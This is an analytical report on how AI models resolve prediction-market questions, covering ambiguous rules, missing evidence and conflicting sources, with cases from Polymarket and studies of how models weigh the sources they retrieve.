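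If the question is read by its purpose, the answer is Yes. People bet on whether the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah would stop by agreement, and a truce with Lebanon that covers Hezbollah is such an agreement in practice. This reading avoids making the result depend on whose name is on the document. But Wilhelm was betting on whose name would be on it, since he expected Hezbollah to refuse.

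UMA's vote went 87% for Yes, and Wilhelm lost his money. Later contracts suggest that Polymarket accepted this reading and saw the gap in its rules. In Accrue's *Israel x Hezbollah Ceasefire extended by...?*, the rules refer to the truce of 16 April as a "ceasefire agreement between Israel and Hezbollah". The rules of another extension market, copied by ClearMarket, rely on statements from the Israeli government and "will not require confirmation from Hezbollah". A resolver that found these later rules could use them to answer the original question, but they show only how Polymarket described the truce afterwards, not what the earlier rules meant to the people who traded on them.

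In both disputes, UMA's voters chose the answer that fit the purpose of the rules, though two famous cases can't establish that voters usually favour purpose, especially as they could defend either ruling from the text. A resolver told to apply the ordinary meaning of the words could easily have answered Yes on the suit and No on the ceasefire, the opposite of UMA's ruling both times. One line in a resolver's prompt, on whether to follow the letter of the rules or their purpose, can therefore reverse a verdict on the same evidence, and traders would need to know about that line before they bet. A resolver that follows purpose must also look outside the rules for what people meant, which makes its verdicts harder to predict.

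Polymarket tries to prevent some disputes by issuing clarifications after a market has opened, according to The Wall Street Journal. These clarifications help an automatic resolver only if it reads the current rules, because a copy saved on the first day would not include them.

### A rule the model made up

In both of these disputes, people had to fill gaps in the rules, but Kota describes a model that replaced an existing rule. The question was whether "Star" would appear on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl* before 1 January 2026. On its own, "Star" could mean a guest performer, a song title or a word in a song. The resolution criteria settled this by specifying how to match words in the lyrics, and the correct answer was Yes.

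One of the three models nevertheless took the question to be whether a person or entity named Star performed on or contributed to the album. It found nobody by that name and answered No, with a confidence of 0.75. Kota calls this criteria fabrication. The model's conclusion follows from its premise, so a reviewer who checked only whether the evidence supported the conclusion might find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to compare the premise with the written criteria.

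The other two models also answered No, but their stated reason was that the word did not occur in the sources on the lyrics. Kota faults them for this because the evidence included articles that covered the lyrics in full. However, the models may not have seen those lyrics, since they received extracted highlights, which his software caps at 2,000 characters by default. The final tally of three votes to none did not show that the models had answered two different questions.

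Shortening a market's criteria can also remove a rule before the model reads it. FutureSearch tells users to copy the criteria word for word, because a summary can drop the exceptions that decide close calls. It calls this the most common reason a forecast disagrees with a market "for the wrong reason", but offers no data. In the ceasefire market, for example, the summary "Yes if Israel and Hezbollah officially agree to a ceasefire" seems fair, but it omits the clause on media reports, which provides much of the textual support for Yes. Chainlink's resolver rewrites every question before it searches, so it could lose a rule each time.

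Kota's results give a little indirect evidence on whether wording changes verdicts. In the study, 486 markets supplied two questions each, such as whether Stripe had gone public and whether Klarna had. Independent voting got only one of the two right in 67 of these markets, and debate did so in 90. Kota suggests that debate makes the models more sensitive to how each outcome is framed.

Framing is only one possible explanation. The two questions in a pair concern different outcomes, and one may simply be harder. Kota says that both used the same retrieved evidence, but the search query contains the question's own text, so the models may have judged one question on pages found for the other. Independent voting also tended to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, which suggests that the subject and the evidence mattered more than the phrasing. It answered about 85% of these questions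 correctly. If the two answers in each pair had been independent, about 123 markets would have had one right and one wrong answer, nearly twice the actual number. Measuring the effect of phrasing directly would require keeping the outcome and evidence fixed, rewording only the rules and counting how many verdicts changed.

### Can a model spot a bad question in advance?

If a model could recognise a question likely to cause trouble, the platform could fix it before anyone placed a bet. Wen and colleagues tested something close to this in a second experiment, giving four models a market's rules and timestamps, with no news about the outcome, and asking whether someone would dispute the market. The prompt included twelve examples, nine of them disputed. The test set paired the remaining 549 disputed markets with 549 random undisputed ones, so guessing would score about 50%.

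| Model | Accuracy | Disputed markets flagged | Undisputed markets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.0% | 34% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.1% | 34% | 26% |
| Qwen Max | 47.3% | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 26% | 46% |

The last column follows from the published accuracy and recall figures. Even the best model missed two-thirds of the disputes. Its false alarms would be a bigger problem on a real platform, where disputes are much rarer than in the test. About 0.4% of the markets in the Polymarket records were disputed. At that rate, only about one in 150 of the markets that Claude flagged would be disputed.

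Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of a market's wording doesn't play a decisive role in whether it is disputed. They think disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports or delays in official confirmation. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

The first reason for doubt is that GPT-4o scored only 40%. On 1,098 markets, random guessing would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so 40% is much too low to be bad luck. Reversing all of GPT-4o's answers would give a score of 60%, better than every model in the test. The rules or timestamps must therefore contain some information about which markets get disputed, and GPT-4o interpreted it the wrong way round. Possibly, question writers add detail when they expect a dispute, and GPT-4o took long, detailed rules as a sign that a dispute was unlikely.

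The test also uses disputes as a stand-in for ambiguity, but people often dispute markets with clear questions because someone proposed an answer too early. If UMA's figure of 80% for such disputes holds here, only about 110 of the 549 disputed markets involved a disagreement over substance, and a model that flagged exactly those 110 would score only 60%. Ambiguity can also go unnoticed. If Zelenskyy had worn only military fatigues that summer, "suit" would still have been undefined, but nobody would have had a reason to dispute the market, so a model that flagged it would have been marked wrong.

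There is some evidence that models miss ambiguity too. Nine of the twelve examples in the prompt were disputed markets, yet Claude flagged the rules as unsafe in only 27% of the test set. Bosse and colleagues used AI to screen their generated questions for clarity, but outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of them still rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Not all 12 were necessarily ambiguous. The rejection rate is also higher than the 3 in 100 that the expert later annulled, perhaps because some flaws don't matter once the outcome is known.

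Comparing the models with experienced traders would help separate these explanations. If traders read the same 1,098 sets of rules and predicted the disputes much better, the models would be missing something in the text. If the traders also scored close to 50% on the disputes that were not about timing, Wen and colleagues' conclusion would be much stronger.

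## What happens when the evidence is missing?

Even when a question has clear rules and a valid answer, the resolver may fail to find the page that settles it. It then has to decide what the lack of a report means. Bosse and colleagues point out that everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland, so finding no news of one is good evidence that it didn't happen. Finding no news of a procurement tender or a new entry on a sanctions list is much weaker evidence, because few outlets cover them.

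### When silence is evidence

Let p be the prior, meaning the probability of the event before anyone searches, and let d be the chance that the resolver would have found the event if it had happened. Assume that nobody reports events that didn't happen. A search can then come back empty in two ways. Either the event happened and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the event didn't happen, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule divides the first of these by their sum:

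P(event | no report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p, the prior probability that the event happened, is 0.3, which is about the share of Yes outcomes on Metaculus. If d, the chance of finding evidence if the event happened, is 0.99, then finding none lowers the probability to about 0.4%. If d is 0.3, the probability only falls to about 23%. A resolver that must choose Yes or No will answer No in both cases because No is more likely, and a trader who sees only the verdict can't tell which case it was.

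Out of 1,000 questions with p = 0.3 and d = 0.3, the event happens in 300. The resolver finds evidence for 90 of these and returns a false No on the other 210. It still answers 79% of the questions correctly, because it gets all 700 non-events right. With d = 0.99, it would return only three false Noes. Whatever the prior, a resolver that answers No when it finds no evidence misses a share 1 − d of the events that happened.

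An event can be well known and still have a low d, because several steps have to succeed. Someone must publish a report before the resolver looks, the search must return it, and the extract the model reads must contain the relevant sentence. In a made-up example where each step works 80% of the time, d is about 0.51, and finding no evidence leaves a 17% chance that the event happened. None of the accuracy tests discussed so far measured d, but a platform could estimate it by running its searches on events it already knows happened.

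### Three false Noes

One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*, an American comedy show with a different host each week. He did, but the search returned ten sources that listed the season's hosts, and none of them mentioned him. All three models answered No and cited his absence from several credible lists.

A list published before the announcement of Powell's episode couldn't have included him, so his absence from it isn't evidence against the episode, and ten such lists are no better than one. According to Kota, every article in the bundle either was published too early or didn't mention him. A second search for Powell's name and the show would probably have found the episode, but Kota's models were limited to their bundle and couldn't run one.

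Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts or projections from 2023 and 2024. The models answered No on the grounds that "forecasts do not count as evidence of an actual crossing". That is true, but the forecasts weren't evidence that the index had stayed below the threshold either. Pages from 2023 and 2024 can't report an index value from 2025, so d was 0. When d is 0, the formula returns p, which means the search provided no information about the outcome.

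Kota classes this as an error in reasoning about time, although better reasoning could only have shown the models that they didn't know the answer. The date filter contributed to the problem because it removes pages published too late but not those published too early. A filter that also required pages to date from after 19 March 2025 would have left an empty bundle, making the gap obvious. Kota would send questions like this to a data provider instead, as UMA's bot does. He writes that the pattern recurs in cryptocurrency and financial questions, but it can't be common in the financial ones, where the confidence-weighted vote got only 2 of 30 wrong.

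In the third case, evidence was missing for only half of the question. The market would resolve Yes if the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 1 January 2027 cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A reconciliation bill is a kind of US budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. According to the sources, the House bill would cut about $625 billion and the Senate bill over $200 billion more than that, or roughly $825 billion. All three models found these figures and recognised that the Senate bill would probably meet the threshold, but they answered No because no page confirmed that a bill had become law.

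Kota argues that the relevant evidence was in the bundle, and so attributes this to a bias the models share. That is only partly right, because the bundle included the amounts but not proof of enactment, and a bill under discussion can still fail or change. The models correctly identified the gap but should not have treated it as a reason for No. A major budget bill becoming law is front-page news, so one search on that point would have had a d close to 1. No is even harder to defend because Kota's thesis dates from 2026, when the market's window was still open. If no bill had become law by then, the correct answer would have been that it was too early to say.

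The prompt may have pushed the models in this direction by telling them to decide based on "definitive evidence" and to prioritize information about outcomes that had already occurred. A model can easily take this to mean that it needs a page confirming the event to answer Yes but no evidence to answer No.

All three cases are false Noes, but Kota picked them to illustrate types of failure and doesn't count how often each type occurs. The cases therefore don't show how common false Noes are, or whether they outnumber false Yeses.

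### Records that a search doesn't reach

Bosse and colleagues used AI to screen questions, but at least one question whose evidence was hard to reach got through. The question was whether the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control would add at least five Venezuela-related people or entities to its sanctions list, under either of two executive orders, between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Gemini agents got it wrong. Bosse and colleagues explain that a lack of Google results doesn't mean there were no additions, which suggests that the agents searched, found nothing and answered No.

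Even a news story about new sanctions might not have settled the question. The resolver has to count only the names linked to Venezuela and check the date and legal basis of each, and it should do this in the sanctions list itself, which is a database.

Search engines mostly index pages with a fixed address. A database record may have no such page until someone types a name or a date into a form, so search engines don't index it, and an agent that only follows links can't open it. On a dynamic page, the first download may contain headings and a script, while the figures load only when a visitor clicks a tab. An agent that reads the downloaded text gets a page on the right subject with no figures, and it can mistake that for a page that reports no events.

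With a long PDF, the agent may have the right document and still miss the right number. Converting the file to plain text can separate figures from their row and column headings, so the model may pick up the previous year's total or another region's. Length limits can also cut off the relevant text. Kota's software can read full pages instead of highlights, but by default this mode stops at 4,000 characters per source, roughly 600 words, so a table on page 80 of a government report would never reach the model.

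Bosse and colleagues found these weaknesses in nearly every agent they had used, including Claude Code and ChatGPT. The exception was OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser and can click and type. Agents with similar abilities may now handle forms and buttons better. Most agents still do well because other sites usually repeat the data, though the agents sometimes misread those secondary sources. The risk is therefore greatest for facts that only one site publishes.

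Browser control helps less when there is no list to check. One of their questions was whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing, or publish a tender, for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman submarine cable by the end of 2025. To confirm a No, the resolver would have to show that none of the bodies involved had done either, and few journalists would have noticed if one had.

The prompt that Bosse and colleagues wrote for their resolver deals with part of this problem. It requires the model to list every Google search word for word, particularly when it is checking whether something exists. A reviewer can use that list to judge how much it means that the model found nothing. Finding nothing after one vague query is weak evidence of absence, whereas finding nothing in a complete search of the sanctions list would be close to proof.

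### A "last updated" stamp

The same prompt instructs the model to look hard for the named source and not to stop at a snippet that suggests an answer. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro follows such instructions poorly. In their example, the question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road-safety grant programme on its awards pages between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The resolver ran in mid-January 2026, so it needed evidence of what the pages had contained weeks earlier.

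Gemini opened the current website, found a "last updated" date within the period and gave its verdict without checking further. Depending on the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to retrieve copies from the period.

Gemini's shortcut has some value. If the stamp is accurate and covers everything on the page, the January version matches the version from the stamped date, and any awards on it were there before the deadline. But the stamp may cover only the main text and not a table or linked file that lists the awards. It also doesn't show whether an earlier version listed awards that someone later removed. Archived copies are better evidence because they show the page itself. One copy from December that lists an award is enough for a Yes, while support for a No depends on how many copies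 the archive holds and how far apart their dates are.

### Strategy's Bitcoin sale

Sometimes no search can find the evidence before the deadline because nobody has published it yet. A Polymarket contract would pay out on Yes if Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026. The company, which holds over 800,000 bitcoin, sold 32 of them between 26 and 31 May. It was the company's first sale since December 2022, according to The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026). Strategy disclosed the sale on 1 June, after the deadline, in a *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) filed with the US securities regulator.

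The market was still open. According to the investment firm Galaxy (2026), the price of Yes rose from about 10 cents to about 80 after the filing. At 1 p.m. Polymarket wrote in a note added to the rules that nothing had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation "does not qualify". Yes fell below 1 cent within seconds. Traders disputed two proposals to settle the market as No, the question went to UMA's token holders, and it settled as No.

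The 10-cent price shows that traders didn't treat the silence as conclusive, even after the deadline. They had reason for some doubt. Michael Saylor, the company's executive chairman, had said on an earnings call that it would "probably sell some Bitcoin to pay a dividend", according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). One trader also said he had seen Strategy move about $30 million in bitcoin to a wallet at an exchange a few days before the filing, which was consistent with a sale but didn't prove one.

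The case for settling by the event rests on the wording of the rules. Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes the rule that the market resolves to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the deadline, and otherwise to No. It does not require the sale to be announced by then. The rules name information from the company as a primary source, which includes the filing. According to Polymarket's documentation, clarifications "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". Two traders have since sued in New York, and ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* (2026) summarises their argument that the sale was the event they were predicting and the filing only documented it.

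One trader added that Polymarket would have closed the market on 31 May if confirmation had been necessary by midnight. This point is weaker, because Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* attributes the continued trading to a quirk of the platform's rules.

The argument for counting only evidence confirmed in time is that a market can't resolve on information that didn't exist at its cutoff. Galaxy presents this as the good-faith defence of the ruling, although it held Yes shares and thinks the ruling was wrong. A company may disclose a sale months later or never, so if late evidence always counts, no verdict of No is ever final. A cutoff for evidence also lets anyone check the verdict against the public record as it stood at that time. Some UMA token holders defended No because the announcement came after the deadline, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale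 sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026). A Polymarket spokeswoman told reporters that clarifications keep settlements consistent with a contract's "stated terms and intended meaning".

This market had no cutoff for evidence until the afternoon after the deadline, about five hours after the first reports of the sale. A cutoff is a sensible rule, but on the rules as written, the verdict was a false No. UMA's vote adds little support for the other reading, because voters treat Polymarket's clarifications as binding and, according to Galaxy, have never overturned one. The later contracts in the series, for 30 June and 31 December, resolved Yes, but they don't favour either reading, because both the sale and the filing came before those deadlines.

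Galaxy goes too far, though, in claiming that everyone who bought Yes predicted the future correctly. Hunter Guo, the student in Mint's headline, bought his contracts after the filing and lost $35,000. The sale was already public by then, so he was betting on how Polymarket would apply its rules. He can still fairly complain that the platform changed the rules.

Galaxy proposes that each market should state from the start whether the event or its confirmation decides the outcome, and what evidence counts. A market could also set two dates, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. Some AI resolvers already have a cutoff date for evidence, even if the rules don't mention one. Kota's search filter allows one extra day, so for a market that resolved on 31 May it would have let in the reports of 1 June, giving the models good grounds to answer Yes. If Strategy had filed on 2 June, the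 same filter would have removed every report of the sale, and the models would probably have answered No.

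## What does a resolver do when credible sources disagree?

A search may also find several credible pages that give different answers. The resolver then needs a reason to choose one, and whether the resolution criteria provide that reason depends on why the pages differ.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Sources often differ because they define something differently. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of search results that contradict each other, gives the example of the world's biggest airport. King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia covers the most land, while Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta handles the most passengers. Both answers are right, so the resolver needs criteria that specify a measure, such as "by passengers". If the criteria specify only "biggest", the resolver has the same problem as with Zelenskyy's suit.

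Some of these conflicts disappear once the resolver reads more of each page. Google's snippets for the query "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but Cattan and colleagues found from the full articles that the dates referred to different things, such as divisions of the company and its first cars. A resolver that works from short extracts, as Kota's does, may mistake such differences for disagreement.

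In other cases, one of the pages is out of date. Search results on how many countries recognise same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when each page appeared. The criteria usually settle this by setting a date, though the newest page isn't always the one to use. For a question about the total on 31 December, a page from the following March may include countries that changed their laws after that date. A similar problem arises when a statistics agency revises its first estimate. Both figures are official, so the criteria have to specify which one counts.

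Sources can also use the same definition and date but disagree about the facts, such as who got more votes. If the resolution criteria name one source as final, that source decides how the question resolves, though it could still be wrong. If the criteria name no source, or name two that disagree, the resolver has to weigh the evidence.

Finally, a page may contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a model trained before a change of government may discount or misread an accurate report that names the new finance minister. Under the criteria, the answer should depend on what the sources show, not on the model's training, but the conflict happens inside the model, where a reviewer can't see it.

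Models don't consistently favour either their training or retrieved text when the two conflict. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reports that earlier studies found models mostly accept retrieved text over their training. But *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites work in which models preferred the page that matched their training when retrieved pages disagreed. Relying on retrieved text doesn't always make answers more accurate, either. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini answered 31% of one set of questions correctly from memory, but only 21% after reading conflicting documents, while Qwen2.5-72B improved from 26.4% to 38.5%. These were general knowledge questions. Market questions are usually about events after training, so the model's memory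 doesn't contain the answer, only background that may be out of date.

Cattan and colleagues asked expert annotators to label the Google results for 458 queries by type of conflict, and they found conflicts in 297. In 115 of these, the pages gave compatible answers to different readings of the query, and in 62 some pages were out of date. Another 115 involved conflicting opinions or research findings, and only 5 came from a plain error. The queries came from datasets known for conflicts, so these proportions don't carry over to prediction markets. Still, definitions and dates explain 177 of the 297 conflicts, and well-written criteria can usually settle both.

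### Who won Venezuela's election?

Sources disagreed about who won Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, and the resolution criteria made the dispute worse. After the vote on 28 July, the National Electoral Council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner with 51.2%, and his price on Polymarket rose to 95%, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*. The opposition announced figures showing that Edmundo González had won. The Carter Center (2025), which had sent election observers, reports that it had no access to the council's detailed results on election night or afterwards, contrary to an agreement the council had signed. *Information Asymmetries and Outside Options on Election Day* (Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles, 2026) treats the official result as fraud.

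Polymarket's rules made "official information from Venezuela" the primary source but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". The case for Maduro is that if official information is primary, reporting matters only when officials are silent or unclear, and the council was neither. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a forum post that reproduces the rules, leans towards Maduro for this reason but still considers the wording ambiguous.

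The case for González rests on "also suffice", which can mean that a consensus of reporting is enough, whatever officials announce. The rules also depended on who "wins", but didn't define the winner as the person the council declares. Official sources can also disagree, as noted in the discussion under the post. After Venezuela's 2018 election, the council declared Maduro the winner, but the National Assembly rejected the result and appointed someone else.

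Traders were divided, and Maduro's price fell to 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August. The next day the market, which had $6.15 million bet on it, resolved to González. Metaculus resolved its own question to Maduro, although its rules allowed official results "or other credible sources". Manifold, another forecasting platform, had avoided the problem because its question asked whom the council would declare the winner, and that wording pointed to Maduro.

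The same event therefore had different correct answers on different platforms. A forecaster who gave Maduro 80% would get a Brier score of 0.04 under Metaculus's verdict and 0.64 under Polymarket's. A trader who backed Maduro on Polymarket and bet against him on Manifold, thinking the bets offset each other, would have lost both. A resolver that copies another platform's verdict can likewise be wrong, even if that verdict is correct under the other platform's rules.

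### When did the shutdown end?

Nobody disputed the facts about the end of the US government shutdown in November 2025. President Trump signed the funding bill on the night of 12 November, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, updated its website on 13 November. Polymarket had a market on the date the shutdown would end. Its rules, as copied by the data site Struct, named OPM's status page as the source and counted the first day on which OPM announced that the government was not shut down, even if the announcement gave a later reopening date. The answer was therefore 13 November.

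Many traders bet on the 12th. *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* (Squiffs and Capozzalo, 2025) reports that the price of that outcome reached 97% before the signing, fell to 72% by 11 p.m. and dropped to 1% at midnight. The market had drawn $30 million in trades in four days. In a large banner, Polymarket had told traders to read the rules and explained that OPM's website would decide the outcome.

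a16z crypto describes the losing traders as people who had correctly predicted the end of the shutdown and lost to "a website admin's delay". They had correctly predicted the signing, but the contract was about the announcement. Unlike the contract on Strategy's Bitcoin sale, this one stated from the start that the announcement would decide the outcome, so No on 12 November was not a false No. a16z crypto has a better point about the design, since a market that depends on a web page also depends on when somebody gets round to editing it.

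This market could easily fool a resolver that searches the news. Reputable outlets would correctly report on 12 November that the president had ended the shutdown, but the resolver would need to recognize that the market depends on when OPM posted its notice. The resolver would also need archived copies of OPM's page or a report about the update, since the live page may not show when the notice first appeared.

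A wider date range or an explicit definition of the end date would have avoided this problem. Orrery's *The market moved* shows a contract on whether the shutdown would end between 12 and 15 November. It reached 100 cents, and Yes was correct whichever of the two end dates a resolver used. For a market about a possible shutdown in 2026, the rules copied on Accrue define the end date as the day the president signs the funding bill or it otherwise becomes law.

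### The same evidence under five rules

A resolver could know everything about both events and still return different verdicts, depending on the rule it follows about sources.

| Rule about sources | Venezuela's winner | End of the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The named official source decides | Maduro | 13 November |
| Official source first, reporting only if it is silent or unclear | Maduro | 13 November |
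| Either source is enough | Both candidates qualify | 12 November |
| A consensus of credible reporting decides | González, if a consensus exists | 12 November |
| A formal act decides (inauguration, or signing the bill) | Maduro | 12 November |

The "either source" rule is the riskiest because it works only while the sources agree. In the Venezuela market, it made two candidates eligible when the market could pay out on only one, as in the chess championship with two winners. In the shutdown market, the rule would give the 12th as the answer, because the press reported the end of the shutdown before OPM did.

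A consensus rule has a different weakness, because it needs a threshold for how many outlets must agree and how plainly they must state the result. An outlet that reports "Maduro declared winner amid fraud claims" endorses neither candidate, but a resolver could count the article for either one. The day after the election, the correct verdict under this rule might have been that there was no consensus yet.

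Some contracts specify what happens if sources disagree. Polymarket's contract on the 2024 US election, described in UMA's *U.S. Presidential Election* (2024), would resolve when the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC all called the race for the same candidate. If they didn't, it would resolve to whoever took office on 20 January 2025. Under the same design, a contract on Venezuela's election would not have resolved until the inauguration in January 2025, when Maduro was sworn in. Traders could have objected that he hadn't won the vote, but they would have known what they were betting on. A later Polymarket contract on Venezuela's leader, copied by Struct, relies first on official information from the government that the UN recognises. It allows information from the UN and a consensus of reporting only if that government doesn't clearly state who is head of state.

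According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, UMA's voters may supplement a market's written rules by using credible reporting more broadly when an outcome is overwhelmingly clear, even without formal confirmation. A resolver that reads only the written rules won't know about this practice, but one that learns of it might wrongly apply it to the shutdown market and answer 12 November.

### Five reports, or one report five times

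When the criteria call for a consensus, a resolver may simply count the pages on each side. This works only if the pages are independent, which can be shown with Bayes' rule written in odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a report if the event happened divided by its probability if the event didn't, given the reports already read. A report that is three times as likely to appear if the answer is Yes as if it is No has a ratio of 3. If five reporters each checked the event for themselves and each report has this ratio, the ratios multiply to 3⁵, or 243 to 1 in favour of Yes. Starting from even odds, the probability of Yes is 99.6%.

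If four of the five pages copy the first, each copy has a ratio of 1, because it would have appeared whether or not the original was right. The total is 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 3 to 1, and the probability of Yes is only 75%. If three newspapers reprint one agency's story and two do their own reporting, there are three independent reports, and the total is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1.

Counting copies as separate sources can reverse the verdict. Suppose five pages copy one story that favors Yes by 3 to 1, and two independent reports each favor No by 3 to 1. Yes leads by five to two in a page count. But the five copies count as only one report, so the odds of Yes are 3 × ⅓ × ⅓, or 1 to 3, and No is the better answer.

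In Venezuela, every article that gave Maduro 51.2% was repeating the electoral council's figure, and articles that relied on the opposition's figures also shared a source. To judge the factual dispute, a resolver would have to find out how many organisations had examined the vote counts themselves, which a list of search results doesn't show. Outlets often rewrite news agency copy, which makes this harder because two articles can look different and still come from one reporter.

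A market price has the same limitation, because traders read the same articles. UMA later built a price check into its Optimistic Truth Bot. If that check had been running when Maduro was trading at 95%, it would have flagged a verdict for González, but the price was that high largely because traders had seen the council's announcement.

### What sways a model

Several experiments have tested how models choose between conflicting texts, but none tested a resolver. They used general questions without resolution criteria or a named source, so they show habits that a model may also have when resolving questions, but not how often those habits cause wrong verdicts.

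Wan and colleagues asked models contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The model read one real web extract that supported Yes and one that supported No, then had to answer Yes or No. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and calculated each extract's win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model adopted its answer. For one model, Llama 2 Chat, the set covered 238 questions and 2,208 extracts.

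Relevance to the question affected an extract's win rate much more than signs of quality did. Opening the extract with a sentence that stated the question it was about raised its win rate substantially, although the sentence added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered the win rate. The models tested are now old, but the result suggests a risk for resolvers. Sites that copy prediction markets print the exact question at the top of the page, so they would look highly relevant even if they contained only odds.

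Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing an extract was, but the ratings had little relation to which extracts the models agreed with in their answers. A resolver's explanation of why it trusted a page may therefore be a poor guide to what decided its verdict.

Wan and colleagues left out the web addresses, so their models couldn't weigh who had published a text. Schuster and colleagues tested how models weigh the publisher. They used an existing dataset of made-up people, buildings, companies and other entities to create 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the entities were fictional, the models couldn't know the answer from training. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual, and measured how much this changed the probability the models gave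 each answer.

Thirteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters ranked government sources first overall, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. So models do respond to credibility, at least when the text clearly names the source.

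Repetition overrode this preference. In one test, a government table disagreed with one from a single social media account. When the researchers pasted the account's table in a second time, all 13 models switched to the account's answer, and the average preference moved by about 30 points. Showing identical tables from two accounts had a similar effect, about 34 points. But when the researchers listed both accounts above a single table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models kept the government's answer.

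The last comparison shows that the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. The independence calculation does nearly the opposite, since a second witness can add a lot of evidence while a second copy adds none. A resolver could therefore give more weight to the same wire story on four websites than to the one official page named in the criteria.

Wang and colleagues found a related effect with real web documents. They took 200 ambiguous questions with two correct answers each, such as the birth year of Michael Jordan (the basketball player or the professor). They kept one document supporting one answer and increased the number supporting the other from one to three. A model that read all the documents together became more likely to leave out the less supported answer, and its score fell by up to 8%. Their full test of 500 questions, which also included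 irrelevant and false documents, was much harder. A response counted only if it included every correct answer and no false one, and the best score with an ordinary prompt was 32.6%.

The order of the sources also matters, so both Schuster and Wan tested each pair in both orders. Schuster and colleagues found that models that more strongly favoured one position in the pair tended to have weaker source preferences. A resolver normally reads its search results in only one order, so the search engine's ranking could affect the verdict when the evidence is closely balanced.

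Even a sound preference for official sources can lead a resolver to the wrong answer. It would help in the shutdown market, where a government page decided the answer. But in the Venezuela market it would favour Maduro under every rule in the table, including the one that relies on credible reporting alone. A model with these habits would also be poorly protected if someone altered the official source or filled the search results with false pages.

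### Whether instructions help

Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and to ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. Retraining worked better. They fine-tuned one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repeated text, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. When government and social media sources disagreed, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. They don't know whether this would carry over to more realistic conflicts.

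Removing copies before the model reads them would be simpler and would have worked in their experiment, where the repeated tables were identical. On the web, a filter would also need to recognise rewritten copies without deleting separate reports that agree.

Another approach is to make the model identify the kind of conflict before it answers. Cattan and colleagues tested this with their 458 queries. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the kind correctly 65.3% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of responses handled the conflict in the expected way, such as using the latest figure or describing both sides of a debate. Asking the model to classify the conflict first raised that share by 9 points on average, and giving it the correct label raised it by 24.

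Those gains probably overstate the benefit to a resolver. Much of the improvement came from contested topics, where the expected response was a neutral summary of both sides. Gemini's score on these topics rose from 36.2% to 73.3% when it classified the conflict first, but a resolver that must answer Yes or No can't return a summary. When the conflict came from outdated or false information and the model had to choose an answer, its score rose only from 74.2% to 75.8%. For queries with one correct answer, telling models the true conflict type changed how often they included that answer by less than one percentage point in every configuration tested. Knowing why sources conflict seems to improve a model's description of the conflict more than its choice of answer.

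Some prompts mention conflicting evidence but still require the model to choose one answer. *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how models handle contradictory documents, used a prompt that tells the model to pay attention to conflicts, choose "the most reliable answer" and respond with a single letter. A reader who sees only that letter can't tell whether the documents agreed.

Changing how the model reads the documents may help more. Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model, let the copies debate, and then combined their answers in a separate step. On questions with conflicting documents and one correct answer, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 27.3% to 43.1%. On their harder test, the score rose only from 32.6% to 34.4%. Kota's debate, which lowered accuracy, gave every model the same bundle, so the two results don't contradict each other.

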